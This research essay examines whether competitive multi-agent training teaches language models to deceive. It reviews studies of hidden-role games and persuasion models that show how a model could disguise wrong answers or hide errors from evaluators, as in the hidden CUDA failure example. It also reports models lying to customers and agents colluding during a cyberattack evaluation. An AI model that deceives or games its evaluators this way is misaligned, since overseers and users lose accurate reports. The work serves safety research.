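In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that multi-agent training, in which agents learn by interacting with one another, is among the most dangerous ways to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. People have skills and motivations that would be dangerous in an AGI, such as deception, manipulation and a desire for power. Ngo finds it plausible that competition between humans drove the evolution of many of these traits. If so, systems trained to answer questions or do other limited tasks might be safer and less inclined to pursue goals.

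Ngo also claims that standard safety methods would not work well in such training, because most of them rely on designing a safe reward. Agents that share a rich environment can learn a great deal that the reward doesn't specify. Evolution selected humans only for genetic fitness, for example, but they developed language because it helped. Developers might also struggle to define good behaviour in a simulated world whose tasks don't resemble any real task they want done. He adds that later training on real tasks may not override dangerous motivations acquired during long multi-agent training.

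Ngo says he doesn't believe all eight claims are true as stated. He mainly doubts a claim about many AIs interacting after deployment, so his doubt does not directly weaken the argument about training. He also lists the more hopeful claim that multi-agent training makes new safety methods possible, such as teaching agents the norms of a group.

The evolutionary argument applies less directly to today's language models than to the agents Ngo had in mind, which would develop much of their intelligence through competition. A language model is trained on many descriptions of lying before any competitive training begins, so it can learn about deception without competition. Competition could still make the model better at deception or quicker to use it.

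A commenter on the essay objected that honesty also arose through multi-agent evolution, so removing competition might also remove some of the pressure towards honesty. The commenter was unsure whether training a system on human approval would make it more or less deceptive. Another commenter replied that honesty evolved because groups benefited when members could make credible commitments or when lying was costly. A single system that learns from a largely unchanging set of humans faces no such pressure, so this commenter expected deception to do better there. That reply makes approval training look more dangerous, which supports the view that competition adds little risk.

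The objection weakens the case against competition more in some games than in others. Players who meet repeatedly and share some interests can gain from a reputation for honesty. In Trust-and-Split, for example, both players earn more over many rounds if they report their hands truthfully and give the coins to whoever values them more. A two-player zero-sum game offers no such joint gain. Werewolf falls in between, because villagers benefit from one another's honest reports but can't be sure who the other villagers are.

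The first commenter also wondered whether AIs that evolved to be honest would be honest only with one another. Similarly, AIs that learn to deceive by competing with one another might deceive only one another.

### Anderson's forecast

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, forecasts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that competitive training of advanced models might lead to conflict, attempts to gain power over other agents, and exploitative strategies in general. He also expects that training models to resist exploitation by other agents may tie them more closely to their current goals. They could then become less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct them or shut them down. This would affect overseers even if the models had learned nothing about deceiving them.

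Anderson supports the forecast with the behaviour of Claude models in a simulated vending business, which Anthropic traced partly to training against adversarial agents. But he notes that public information shows developers training models only to work as subagents, which take instructions from a coordinating agent. That cooperative training may also be dangerous. OpenAI believes it was an important reason its agents deferred to one another when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

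Developers might try to prevent exploitative play by adding a language-model grader that penalises it. Anderson doubts this would be enough. If exploitation still helps a model win, training rewards the model for exploiting opponents in ways the grader doesn't detect. That would reward the model for misleading an evaluator as well as an opponent.

### From opponents to overseers

Without such a grader, the overseers are not part of the game, so the reply still needs evidence that what a model learns by beating opponents affects how it treats the overseers.

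The skill and the habit could carry over separately. A model might become better at judging what an engineer has failed to notice but still report its own mistakes honestly. Or it might become more willing in general to profit from other people's errors, including those of its overseers. Hammond and colleagues listed as largely unanswered the question of whether the effects of multi-agent training persist after further training or on tasks unlike the training tasks. To show that competition adds much risk, the reply's supporters need evidence that a model with game training misleads its overseers more often, or more successfully, than the same model with human-feedback training alone.

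## Whether predicting evaluators and exploiting beliefs are different targets

Both sides of the dispute oversimplify what each kind of training rewards. In their shorthand, human-feedback training rewards predicting evaluators, and competitive training rewards exploiting what opponents believe. If this were accurate, competitive training would clearly teach something new.

Let v be an evaluator's verdict, 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Three rewards are easy to confuse:

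- Prediction: the model sees an answer, states a probability q that the evaluator will approve it, and receives −(v − q)².
- Approval: the model writes the answer itself and receives v.
- Zero-sum payoff: the model makes a move a, its opponent makes a move b, and the model receives u(a, b) while the opponent receives −u(a, b).

Training on approval rewards a prediction only if the prediction changes what the model writes. A forecaster who gives a hopeless answer no chance of approval gets the highest possible prediction reward, 0, but a model that writes the same answer gets no approval, however clearly it foresaw the rejection. A model that writes sound answers can win approval nearly every time with no idea who is judging. Likewise, foreseeing an opponent's move b helps only if it leads to a better choice of a.

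In human-feedback training, the reward for predicting the evaluator trains the reward model, not the language model. The argument that competition adds little therefore also depends on the premise that predicting the evaluator is an easy way for the language model to raise approval. That premise is doubtful for tasks the model can do well, but more plausible for tasks that the model can't do and the evaluator can't check.

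### Persuading an evaluator who knows the trick

An evaluator can be rational, know exactly how a model behaves and still approve many wrong answers. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to order and what to ask witnesses, but he must report the results in full. The investigation that wins him the most convictions points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that he designed the investigation to win convictions.

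The same arithmetic applies to a model's answers. Suppose that 30% of them are correct, that the model can identify which, and that the evaluator approves any answer at least 50% likely to be correct. If all the answers look alike, the evaluator approves none. If the model shows which are wrong, the evaluator approves the 30% that are correct. If the model makes 3/7 of the wrong answers, or 30% of all answers, look exactly like the correct ones, then half of the answers that look correct are correct. That just meets the evaluator's threshold, so it approves the whole group, which is 60% of all answers.

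No presentation can get this evaluator to approve more than 60% of answers, because at least half of the approved answers must be correct and only 30% of all answers are. An evaluator who required 90% confidence would approve at most 33%, because the model could then disguise only one of every 21 wrong answers.

The evaluator gains no accuracy by reading these answers. Out of 100, the evaluator wrongly approves 30, rightly approves 30 and rightly rejects 40, so 70 verdicts are correct. Rejecting all 100 unread would also give 70 correct verdicts, because 70 of the answers should be rejected.

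The model's gain depends on how the evaluator turns beliefs into a score. The table gives the average reward under four scoring rules. Evaluators using the first three rules know what share of wrong answers the model disguises, while the last evaluator is credulous and approves every answer that looks right.

| Wrong answers made to look right | Approves at 50% confidence | Scores by confidence | Scores by confidence squared | Credulous |
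|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3/7 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| All | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

If the score equals the evaluator's confidence, disguise makes no difference, because every answer that looks better than it is makes the rest less credible. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that persuasion can help only when the response is not a straight-line function of belief. A yes-or-no verdict, such as the thumbs up that Williams and colleagues studied, meets that condition. If the score is the square of the confidence, the best policy is to disguise nothing. The credulous evaluator rewards disguising everything, and approves 100% of the answers when 70% are wrong.

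A more capable model may have less reason to reveal which of its answers are wrong. Consider an evaluator who approves any answer that seems at least 50% likely to be correct. If 60% of the model's answers were correct and the evaluator couldn't tell which, it would approve them all. Revealing the wrong ones would reduce approval to 60%.

This example doesn't show whether training on approval teaches a model to represent beliefs. The best share of wrong answers to disguise depends on the evaluator's threshold, and a model could work out that share by reasoning about the evaluator. But training could also reach roughly the right share by trial and error. Either way, the model has to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, because otherwise it couldn't disguise some of the wrong ones and reveal the rest.

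### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Real annotators rarely know a model's habits as well as the judge knows the prosecutor's, and they often see only part of the work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this case. They compare two measures of a policy π. J(π) is the average quality of its work, and J_obs(π) is the average quality that a human would estimate from what is visible. Standard human-feedback training maximises J_obs. The two measures are related by

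J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the human overestimates the work and E⁻ the average amount by which the human underestimates it.

Lang and colleagues define two faults that a policy can show relative to a reference policy. It shows "deceptive inflation" if it raises both the human's overestimates and J_obs, which measures how good the work looks to the human. It shows "overjustification" if it reduces the human's underestimates but lowers J, which measures how good the work is. They prove that if training settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the best one. The proof assumes that the same work always looks the same to the human. The trained policy looks at least as good as the best one but is worse, so J_obs minus J must be larger for the trained policy. That requires larger overestimates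 or smaller underestimates.

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The human reads only a log. If CUDA fails to install, the log shows an error unless the assistant has added an instruction that suppresses error messages. Installing only the drivers scores 1 point. A visible CUDA failure brings the total to −4, and a hidden one brings it to −4 − r, where r is how much the human dislikes concealment.

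When the log mentions only the drivers, the human can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. If s is the probability the human gives to a hidden failure, the human values this log at 1 − s(5 + r). Hiding a failure looks better than showing it when that exceeds −4, which means when

s < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 5, training favours hiding errors unless the human thinks the chance of concealment is at least 50%. If r is 1, the human must put that chance above 83% to prevent this. In simulations, the trained policies switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly where the formula predicted.

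A more suspicious evaluator can make the trained policy worse. When installing CUDA will probably fail, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop. But a very suspicious human reads the short log as a sign of concealment, so training favours attempting the CUDA installation in full view. Lang and colleagues compare this overjustification to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

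They also show that the gap between J_obs and J disappears if the human knows the policy, reasons perfectly and scores work by its expected quality. The judge in the persuasion example also knows the policy and reasons perfectly, but she gives a yes-or-no verdict. Knowing how a model behaves therefore fully protects an evaluator only if they can give graded scores, rather than just approve or reject.

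Lang and colleagues define deception only by what a policy does and how the human's estimate changes, so an assistant could meet the definition through habit alone, without modeling the evaluator. They cite Wen and colleagues' study of time-limited evaluators as evidence that such deception occurs in practice.

### What an opponent gains from information

Approval and a zero-sum payoff differ most clearly in what happens when the other party learns more. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, state that extra information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, giving an opponent information can never raise one's own equilibrium payoff. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum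 Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* confirms that knowing more helps each player even when both have private information. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that in other kinds of game, a player may prefer not to receive information because the others would know about it.

Approval training rewards the model for informing the evaluator when its work is good. In the persuasion example, the model wins approval for none of its answers if they all look alike, and for 30% of them if it shows which are right. Overjustification occurs because approval can reward proof of good work too much. Approval also rewards improving the work itself, whereas a poker player can't improve her cards. If the evaluator approves any answer it considers at least 50% likely to be correct, each extra correct answer can bring two extra approvals, until half of the answers are correct and the model can win approval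 for all of them.

The result about information applies to equilibrium play, but revealing true information can help against a particular opponent. For example, a poker player might show one strong hand so that a nervous opponent will fold to her next bluff. A player who acts on private information also usually gives some of it away, since a bet suggests a good hand. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their methods closely resemble earlier work on repeated zero-sum games in which one player knows more than the other. Judging how much to let someone else infer is useful for winning both approval and games.

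A single bet in poker shows what equilibrium play does with an opponent's beliefs. The pot holds 1 unit. The bettor knows whether her hand wins, and the caller knows only that it wins a quarter of the time. She can bet 1 unit or give up the pot. If she bets, he can fold and lose the pot, or call by putting in 1 unit of his own, after which the better hand takes everything. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the solution for a pot of K units and a winning probability of P:

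probability of betting with a losing hand = (1/(1 + K)) · (P/(1 − P))

probability of calling = K/(1 + K)

With K = 1 and P = 1/4, the bettor bluffs with a sixth of her losing hands and the caller calls half the time. In 24 typical deals, she gets six winning hands and 18 losing ones. She bets all six winners and three of the losers, so she bluffs once for every two bets with a winning hand.

A caller gains nothing from knowing this ratio. If he calls, he risks 1 unit to win 2 and wins a third of the time, so on average calling gains him exactly as much as folding. The table shows the bettor's total winnings over 24 deals.

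| Bettor's strategy with losing hands | Caller always folds | Caller always calls | Caller calls half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff with 3 of 18 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Never bluff | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Always bluff | 24 | −6 | 9 |

If the bettor showed her cards, the caller would fold to all six winning hands and she would win 6 units. She wins the other 3 units in the top row because he doesn't know which bets are bluffs. This is belief exploitation, because she gains from his incomplete knowledge, but it requires no opponent modeling. The right number of bluffs depends on the odds of a winning hand, the pot and the bet, not on who is calling. If she bets half the pot, for example, she should bluff only once for every three bets with a winning hand, a ratio *Card Player* magazine also gives.

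The bettor and the prosecutor use the same method. The bettor bluffs just often enough to leave the caller indifferent between calling and folding, and the prosecutor includes just enough innocent defendants among those he presents as guilty to leave the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Training for approval and training for competition can therefore reward much the same mixture of truth and pretence.

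### The reward model as a fixed opponent

The other rows of the table show what the bettor can gain by studying a particular caller. Bluffing every time wins 24 units instead of 9 against someone who always folds, but loses 6 against someone who always calls. Modeling an opponent helps only as long as the opponent keeps to a habit.

If a frozen reward model overrates a certain tone or kind of evidence, it will keep doing so for the whole training run, however often the language model exploits this. In self-play poker, by contrast, a copy that always folded would lose repeatedly and learn to call, so constant bluffing would stop working. Human-feedback training may therefore reward exploiting the weaknesses of one particular evaluator more than self-play rewards exploiting those of one particular opponent. People who worry about competition tend to assume the reverse, that it gives a model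 more reason to study its victim.

Freezing a reward model can also make a sceptical evaluator credulous. For example, annotators might rate answers from an early version of a model, when 80% of its confident answers are right, so the reward model learns to score confidence highly. Further training then makes the language model confident about wrong answers too, until only 30% of its confident answers are right. An evaluator who kept track of this would stop trusting the confident tone, but the frozen reward model still scores it as highly as before. For the language model, this resembles moving from the first column of the persuasion table to the last, where disguising every wrong answer earns full approval.

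The KL penalty limits the effect, and so does retraining the reward model on new comparisons, because the reward model then adapts to the policy, though slowly. Some weaknesses, such as giving higher scores for extra spaces, may also be specific to the reward model and useless against an overseer. The danger comes from the mistakes that the reward model has learned from people.

Even a player who sticks to optimal strategies can gain by knowing something about how opponents go wrong. In *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy solve a game in which hands range from 0 to 1 and the second player may bet if the first does not. With bets the size of the pot, a third of the first player's bets are again bluffs, made with her worst hands rather than her middling ones. She has more than one optimal strategy, and they earn the same against perfect play but profit from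 different mistakes. One does better against an opponent who is too timid to bet a good hand, and another against an opponent who folds that hand when she bets. Ferguson and colleagues prefer the first because an opponent needs to be only slightly too timid to make that mistake.

### How far self-play gets towards equilibrium

Someone who thinks competition adds risk can reply that real self-play stops far short of equilibrium. The solution to a single poker bet fits on two lines, but Werewolf played in open conversation allows far more strategies than a training run can try. Before equilibrium, self-play rewards whatever beats the current opponent. In rock, paper, scissors, two learners can cycle through the three moves without ever settling on an even mixture. A model and its copy also tend to share blind spots, so a lie that neither can detect may keep working for a long time. Many game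 experiments don't use pure self-play anyway, and He and colleagues' main set-up had a fixed opponent.

This reply weakens the claim that self-play teaches a model to ignore its opponent's habits. It doesn't show that self-play rewards studying an opponent's habits more than human-feedback training rewards studying an evaluator's, because human-feedback training also stops well before reaching maximum reward.

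*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) provides some early evidence on how far self-play gets. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser trained small neural networks, not language models, in a grid game called Rescue the General. Four blue soldiers must drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find the general and shoot him, and one neutral green player harvests trees. The players can't talk. Blue players can't see who is on which side, while red can see the role of anyone in view. A red soldier who behaves like a blue one might get close to the general before blue realises the danger.

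The researchers trained four sets of players on the ordinary rewards of the game. In another four sets, red also received a bonus for actions that would mislead an observer about its role:

bonus = −log [ P(action | red) / P(action) ]

Here P(action | red) is the probability the observer would assign to the action if the player were red, and P(action) is the average probability across all the roles the player might have, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each role is. Red loses 0.69 if the action seems twice as likely from a red player as from an average one, and gains 0.69 if it seems half as likely. The training algorithm scaled these amounts so that the bonus made up about a quarter of red's reward in early tests.

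By the end of training, blue players gave the true role an average probability of 0.707 when they faced ordinary red players, and 0.617 when red had been rewarded for deception. A blue player who ignored the game and used only the number of players in each role would have scored 0.659. Rewarding red for deception therefore seems to have made blue players less accurate than if they had ignored the game, though the margins of error, 0.07 and 0.08, are wide enough that the two results' ranges overlap.

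Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale from −10 (blue rescues the general) to 10 (red kills him). Red still usually lost, and the improvement appeared only late in training. But the bonus gave red a second goal that could have distracted it from winning, so it shouldn't have improved red's results if ordinary self-play had already found red's best strategy. This suggests that self-play had missed some deception that would have raised red's score, though the evidence is indirect because the scores were measured against a mixture of opponents from all eight runs, not only those each red player had trained with.

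Aitchison and colleagues report that without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. They suggest that deception may have been worth less to red than they expected, or that effective deception was hard to learn. Red's higher score with the bonus favours the second explanation. The researchers also removed a player from a randomly chosen team at the start of half the training games, because otherwise one side sometimes became so dominant in self-play that learning stopped.

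These results support the claim that real self-play falls short of equilibrium, but not the claim that competition reliably teaches deception. Red had private information, a direct conflict with blue and tens of millions of moves of practice, and it still didn't learn to mislead blue from the game's rewards alone. A language model might learn faster, because its training text describes lying and it can talk to the players it is trying to mislead.

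The neutral green player became deceptive without a bonus, even though its interests conflicted with nobody's. The researchers suspect that red had begun to imitate green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green, so green had to hide its role to survive. If they are right, green learned to deceive because blue's suspicion endangered it, not because it was competing over the general.

The experiment also separated predicting beliefs from exploiting them. Each player had a second network that learned to predict the other players' roles and actions, and what they were predicting about that player. Red had this network in both groups, but acted to mislead blue only when the network's estimates became part of red's reward. The network that chose red's moves shared no parameters with the prediction network, so it couldn't use the predictions directly. A language model has no such separation,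 so whatever it learns about an evaluator's beliefs is available when it generates text.

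## What models trained on games learn, and what carries over

Language models may learn things from games that the small neural networks in Rescue the General did not. He et al. trained language models on hidden-role games and tested them in unfamiliar games, against an unfamiliar opponent, and in conversations outside any game.

### Win rates in familiar and unfamiliar games

In training, a Qwen3 model first imitated turns from 292 games that stronger models had won, which taught it the required format and some restraint in what it revealed. It then played Werewolf, Undercover and Insider against Gemma-3-27B, with a reward for winning. In Undercover, four players share a secret word and two others hold a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that the rest are trying to guess. The researchers kept three other games, Spyfall,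 Resistance and Chameleon, for testing.

After imitation, the four-billion-parameter model won 57% of its matches in the three games it was trained on, and after 180 updates of reinforcement learning it won 81%. In the three held-out games, its win rate rose from 40% to 54%. The original model, when given a strategy guide written by GPT-5, won only 42% of matches in the trained games and 43% in the held-out games.

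The gain in held-out games is much less certain than the gain in trained ones. He et al. report the version of the model that did best in the held-out games, which overstates the gain. When they repeated the run, the model again reached 81% in the trained games but won only 38% of the held-out ones, slightly less than before reinforcement learning. Ten further runs, with half as many games per update, averaged 46% in the held-out games.

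Longer training also made the model worse at the held-out games. When the main run continued to 240 updates, its win rate in those games fell to 45%, while its win rate in the trained games rose to 86%. In Chameleon, a hidden player who is caught can still win by naming the secret word. After 180 updates, the model correctly guessed "rabbit" in one such game. After 240 updates, in the same situation, it said "I need to eat some cheese" and guessed "moo", its own earlier clue.

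The researchers also rated the models on 17 competitive games of several kinds. The four-billion-parameter model improved at hidden-role games, but its results in bluffing games did not change significantly. This counts against the idea that the model had learned a general skill at taking advantage of false beliefs, since such a skill should also help with bluffing.

### Finding hidden players and staying hidden

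He and colleagues measured win rates separately for the majority side and the hidden side, against Gemma-3-27B and against Qwen3.8-27B, which had no part in the training. The table gives the rates over all six games.

| Trained model's side and opponent | After imitation | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
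| Hidden, against Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority side gained about 16 points against either opponent. The hidden side gained 22 points against Gemma but none against Qwen3.8. Each figure comes from 360 games, so the test could have missed a gain of a few points against Qwen3.8, but not a gain of 22.

One would expect this from training against a fixed opponent. He and colleagues suggest that a model might need a wider range of opponents to learn deception that works on new ones. Their experiment can't rule that out, because every run they tested for this used Gemma alone.

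Some skill at staying hidden carried over, but it came from imitating stronger players. The original model won 26.7% of its games as the hidden side against Qwen3.8, and training it to copy those players' turns raised this to 37.5%. Later training that rewarded the model for winning brought no further gain.

Zhang and colleagues also found that skill at finding hidden players carries over. They trained a model to play the good side in nine-player Werewolf, then tested it against nine different models playing the wolves. It won between 72% and 96% of the games. They did not test trained wolves against unfamiliar villagers.

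The majority side in He and colleagues' study improved in large part by learning to coordinate, which may explain why its training also worked against a new opponent. In Werewolf, one villager, the Seer, learns each night whether a chosen player is a werewolf. After reinforcement learning, the Seer disclosed what it had found in 63% of its speeches, up from 35%. All the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, and won 36 of those. Before training, they did so in 15 games and won nine. Sharing information and voting together helps against any werewolf, and doesn't require a villager to work out what the werewolves believe.

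### From false statements to false accusations

The hidden side's style of deception also changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled each speech and was given every player's role, but not which version of the model was playing. The share of speeches in which a hidden player accused someone it knew to be innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 34% after 180 updates and 40% after 240. The share containing a statement the player knew to be false fell from 13% to 8% and then 7%. White lies, such as pretending to agree with someone, also became less common.

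He and colleagues attribute the change to what other players can check. If a werewolf lies about how somebody voted, other players can use the game record to disprove it. An accusation is safer. In one game of Resistance, the model, playing a spy, said of a loyal player, "Robert's consistent push for himself is very suspicious," and nothing in the record could refute that. Training to win seems to have moved the model towards deception that its listeners couldn't disprove.

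A simpler explanation, that the model learned to name a suspect whichever side it was on, doesn't explain all of the rise in false accusations. Villagers benefit from rallying votes against someone, and a werewolf with the same habit will usually name an innocent player. Both behaviours became more common at first, with the share of village-side speeches calling for a vote rising from 8% to 32%. But by 240 updates that share had fallen to 14%, while false accusations had become still more common.

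The fall in false statements also excludes the game Undercover, where the hidden players described the other side's word as if it were their own in half of their speeches after 180 updates. False statements became rarer where other players could expose them, but remained common in Undercover, which depends on them.

Another trick, copying opponents, required even less insight into other players. After 120 updates, 45% of the hidden side's speeches nearly repeated something an opponent had said, compared with 2% after imitation training. In one game of Chameleon, the model didn't know the secret word, so it repeated another player's clue, "wool". It then repeated the group's accusation against a player whose clue had been "south". All five players voted for that innocent player, and the model won. It had exploited the others' ignorance of its role, but a rule as simple as "say what the others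 say" would have been enough to do that. By 240 updates, the copying had almost disappeared.

The experiment did not measure what the opponents believed, so it can't show whether the model had learned to track their beliefs. The researchers labeled speeches that reasoned about another player's knowledge, but those labels were less reliable than the labels for false accusations.

### Honesty outside the games

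He and colleagues used *AI-LieDar* (2024) to test whether any of this carried over to ordinary conversation. The test has 60 scenarios, based on psychological research into why people lie, in which telling the truth conflicts with a goal the model has been given. In one exchange, the model was selling a product with a known zipper fault. The original Qwen3 model told the customer there were "no known issues", while the model that had imitated winning players disclosed the fault.

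GPT-6-Luna played the human in 290 conversations and judged the results. It counted concealing the truth or giving an evasive answer as a partial lie, and stating something untrue as falsification.

| Version of the model | Truthful | Partial lie | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
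| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

After 240 updates of game training, falsification had fallen from 47% at the end of imitation to 31%, and partial lies had risen from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations showed no statistically significant change. Game training therefore made the model less likely to lie outright without making it more honest. In every version after imitation, roughly three quarters of conversations contained a lie of either kind.

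Whether this change would help an overseer depends on how the overseer works. An overseer who checks a model's statements against records can catch a false one, but has no statement to check when the model leaves something out. If the overseer questions the model directly, they might notice an evasive answer and press for a better one, but they could believe a confident falsehood and stop asking.

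In these conversations, as in the games, the model moved away from statements that someone could prove false. This may be because it said less overall. After reinforcement learning, it took no action on about 4% of its turns, compared with 0.1% before. A model that says less will leave more out, even if it has learned nothing about concealment.

The experiment also did not compare the model with a copy given the same amount of further training on human approval, or on a task without opponents. Any reinforcement learning might have changed the model's answers in a similar way. The largest change appeared after 240 updates, when the model's play in unfamiliar games had already deteriorated.

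The people in these conversations and all the players in the games were simulated, and the models were small by the standards of late 2026. *AI-LieDar* also gives the model a reason to lie. When it removed that reason, the rate of truthful behaviour rose by about 40%. The test shows how a model treats a customer when honesty might lose a sale, which is a different question from whether it would hide its own mistakes from the engineers responsible for it.

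### Deception that spreads through instructions

*Evolving Deception* reports that deception carries over much more readily. In its Bidding Arena, two agents compete for a client's contract, and each has a private profile describing its true abilities, costs and schedule. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who sees the profiles and counts false claims.

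After a session, the researchers let an agent reflect on what happened and rewrite its own instructions once. They did not change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so removing the new instructions restores the original model. The study therefore shows what capable models work out when they try to win, but it does not show what competitive training would teach them.

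GPT-5 won 6% of contracts before a rewrite and 48% after it, even though nobody had told it that deception was allowed. The share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. But the models were already deceiving clients before they had learned anything from competition. With no mention of deception in their instructions, each of the six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of its first single-turn sessions.

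The researchers also tested instructions from one scenario in nine others. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-Max won every contract with instructions written with encouragement to mislead. Qwen3-Max won 67% with instructions written to favour honesty, while agents that had not rewritten their instructions won between 11% and 22%. Honest strategies therefore also carried over, but less well. All the scenarios involved bidding for contracts, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent would begin to deceive its overseers.

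### Winning without deceiving

Mirakhor's evidence that agents can win without deceiving comes from the video game Among Us, in which crewmates complete tasks on a spaceship while one or two impostors secretly kill them. The crew can hold meetings and vote to eject a suspect. Across 8,718 games, 21 existing models stated before and after each meeting how likely they thought it was that each other player was an impostor. Mirakhor could then score an impostor's deception as

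average over crewmates of (suspicion before the meeting − suspicion after it)

A positive deception score means that the crew became less suspicious of the impostor. When different models played each other, those that won more often as crewmates were also better at identifying impostors, with a correlation of 0.81. Among impostors, winning had a correlation of only 0.22 with the deception score, compared with 0.47 for a measure that combined kills with survival.

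When models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had negative deception scores. Mirakhor takes this to mean that they won without manipulating beliefs, but the scores don't establish that. If crewmates interpret evidence correctly, a meeting will on average increase their suspicion of a real impostor, however well the impostor lies.

The persuasion example from the previous section shows why. The evaluator begins with a 70% suspicion of every answer. Under the best possible disguise, 30 of the 70 wrong answers end up at 50% suspicion and the other 40 at 100%, so average suspicion of the wrong answers rises from 70% to 79%. Mirakhor's measure would therefore give this deceiver a negative score, even though the disguise doubled the number of approvals from 30 to 60.

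The weak correlation with winning is a better reason to doubt that impostors win by changing minds. Milkowski (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, using another 1,100 games of Among Us. The agents mostly gave evasive answers instead of lying outright. They were more evasive under social pressure, but evasion rarely helped them win. So models can favour evasion in such games without being trained to win them.

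If deception contributes little to winning, a model rewarded for winning will learn it slowly at best. In one of Zhang and colleagues' Werewolf runs, the average reward from wins rose to 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden evil team tries to sabotage missions, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39. The result of a game depends on many speeches and votes by several players, so a good argument can earn nothing if a teammate makes a mistake.

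The Assassin role in Avalon was an exception. If the good team completes its missions, this evil player can still win by identifying Merlin, a good player with secret knowledge. A model that always played the Assassin improved steadily when rewarded only for winning. That reward depended largely on reading other players, and the model learned to do this, saying very little during the game and saving its effort for the final guess.

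Zhang and colleagues had more success when they rewarded particular skills directly. Training a small Qwen model to infer players' teams in Avalon raised its accuracy from about 55% to 78%. In another task, models played a Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and tries to protect it. They rewarded the Minion when other players voted for an innocent player of its choice. Training improved DeepSeek-7B's success at drawing those votes by 28.7%, but Qwen3-4B's by only 2.1%.

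He and colleagues got steadier improvement by rewarding wins, possibly because their model first imitated good players and then played each starting position eight times, which made it easier to tell good play from luck. Even so, the Minion result suggests that the danger depends partly on what a developer rewards. Rewarding a model for redirecting votes away from a guilty player directly trains it to deceive, and some models learn to do this well.

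### Tracking beliefs and reasoning

A model might learn to track what others believe without becoming more deceptive, but that skill could later help it mislead an overseer. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others "theory of mind". If a general form of this ability is hard to teach even by rewarding it directly, competitive games are less likely to teach it as a by-product.

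Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about characters' beliefs. In a typical story, someone leaves a room before an object is moved, and so is wrong about where it is. They trained on every combination of three collections of such questions and kept a fourth, OpenToM, for testing.

The model became much better at the kinds of questions it had practised. Training on one collection of conversations raised its accuracy on that collection from 27% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the original model scored 59.2% when prompted to reason step by step.

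Results on one collection of questions about stories suggest that the model went wrong by learning patterns in how the stories were written, as Sarangi and Salam concluded. Some of the questions ask what one character believes, and harder ones ask what one character thinks another thinks a third believes, and so on. After practising on up to three levels of belief, the model answered 94% of four-level questions correctly but only 73% of one-level questions, which should be easier for a reader who followed the characters' beliefs. *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (Sarangi and Salam, 2026), a later version of the work, also reports that occasional improvements on new tests appeared unpredictably during training and did not extend to other tests.

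*ToM-RL* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that a model of the same size learned to answer belief questions in unfamiliar datasets after similar training. But *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* found that models could reach up to 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks by exploiting accidental patterns. Questions about beliefs were especially vulnerable, because a model can often answer them by tracking where objects and people are. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to represent beliefs.

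These results all come from small models answering questions about stories. Games might teach models to track others' beliefs better, because a player has to act on its beliefs about others and does worse when they are wrong. Larger models may also learn this more easily. But experiments have not yet shown that learning to win games teaches a language model to track beliefs outside those games.

The evidence that general reasoning carries over is stronger. Liu and colleagues trained a model through self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games contained no such questions. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7%. They found that habits such as working through a problem case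 by case appeared in both the games and the mathematical solutions.

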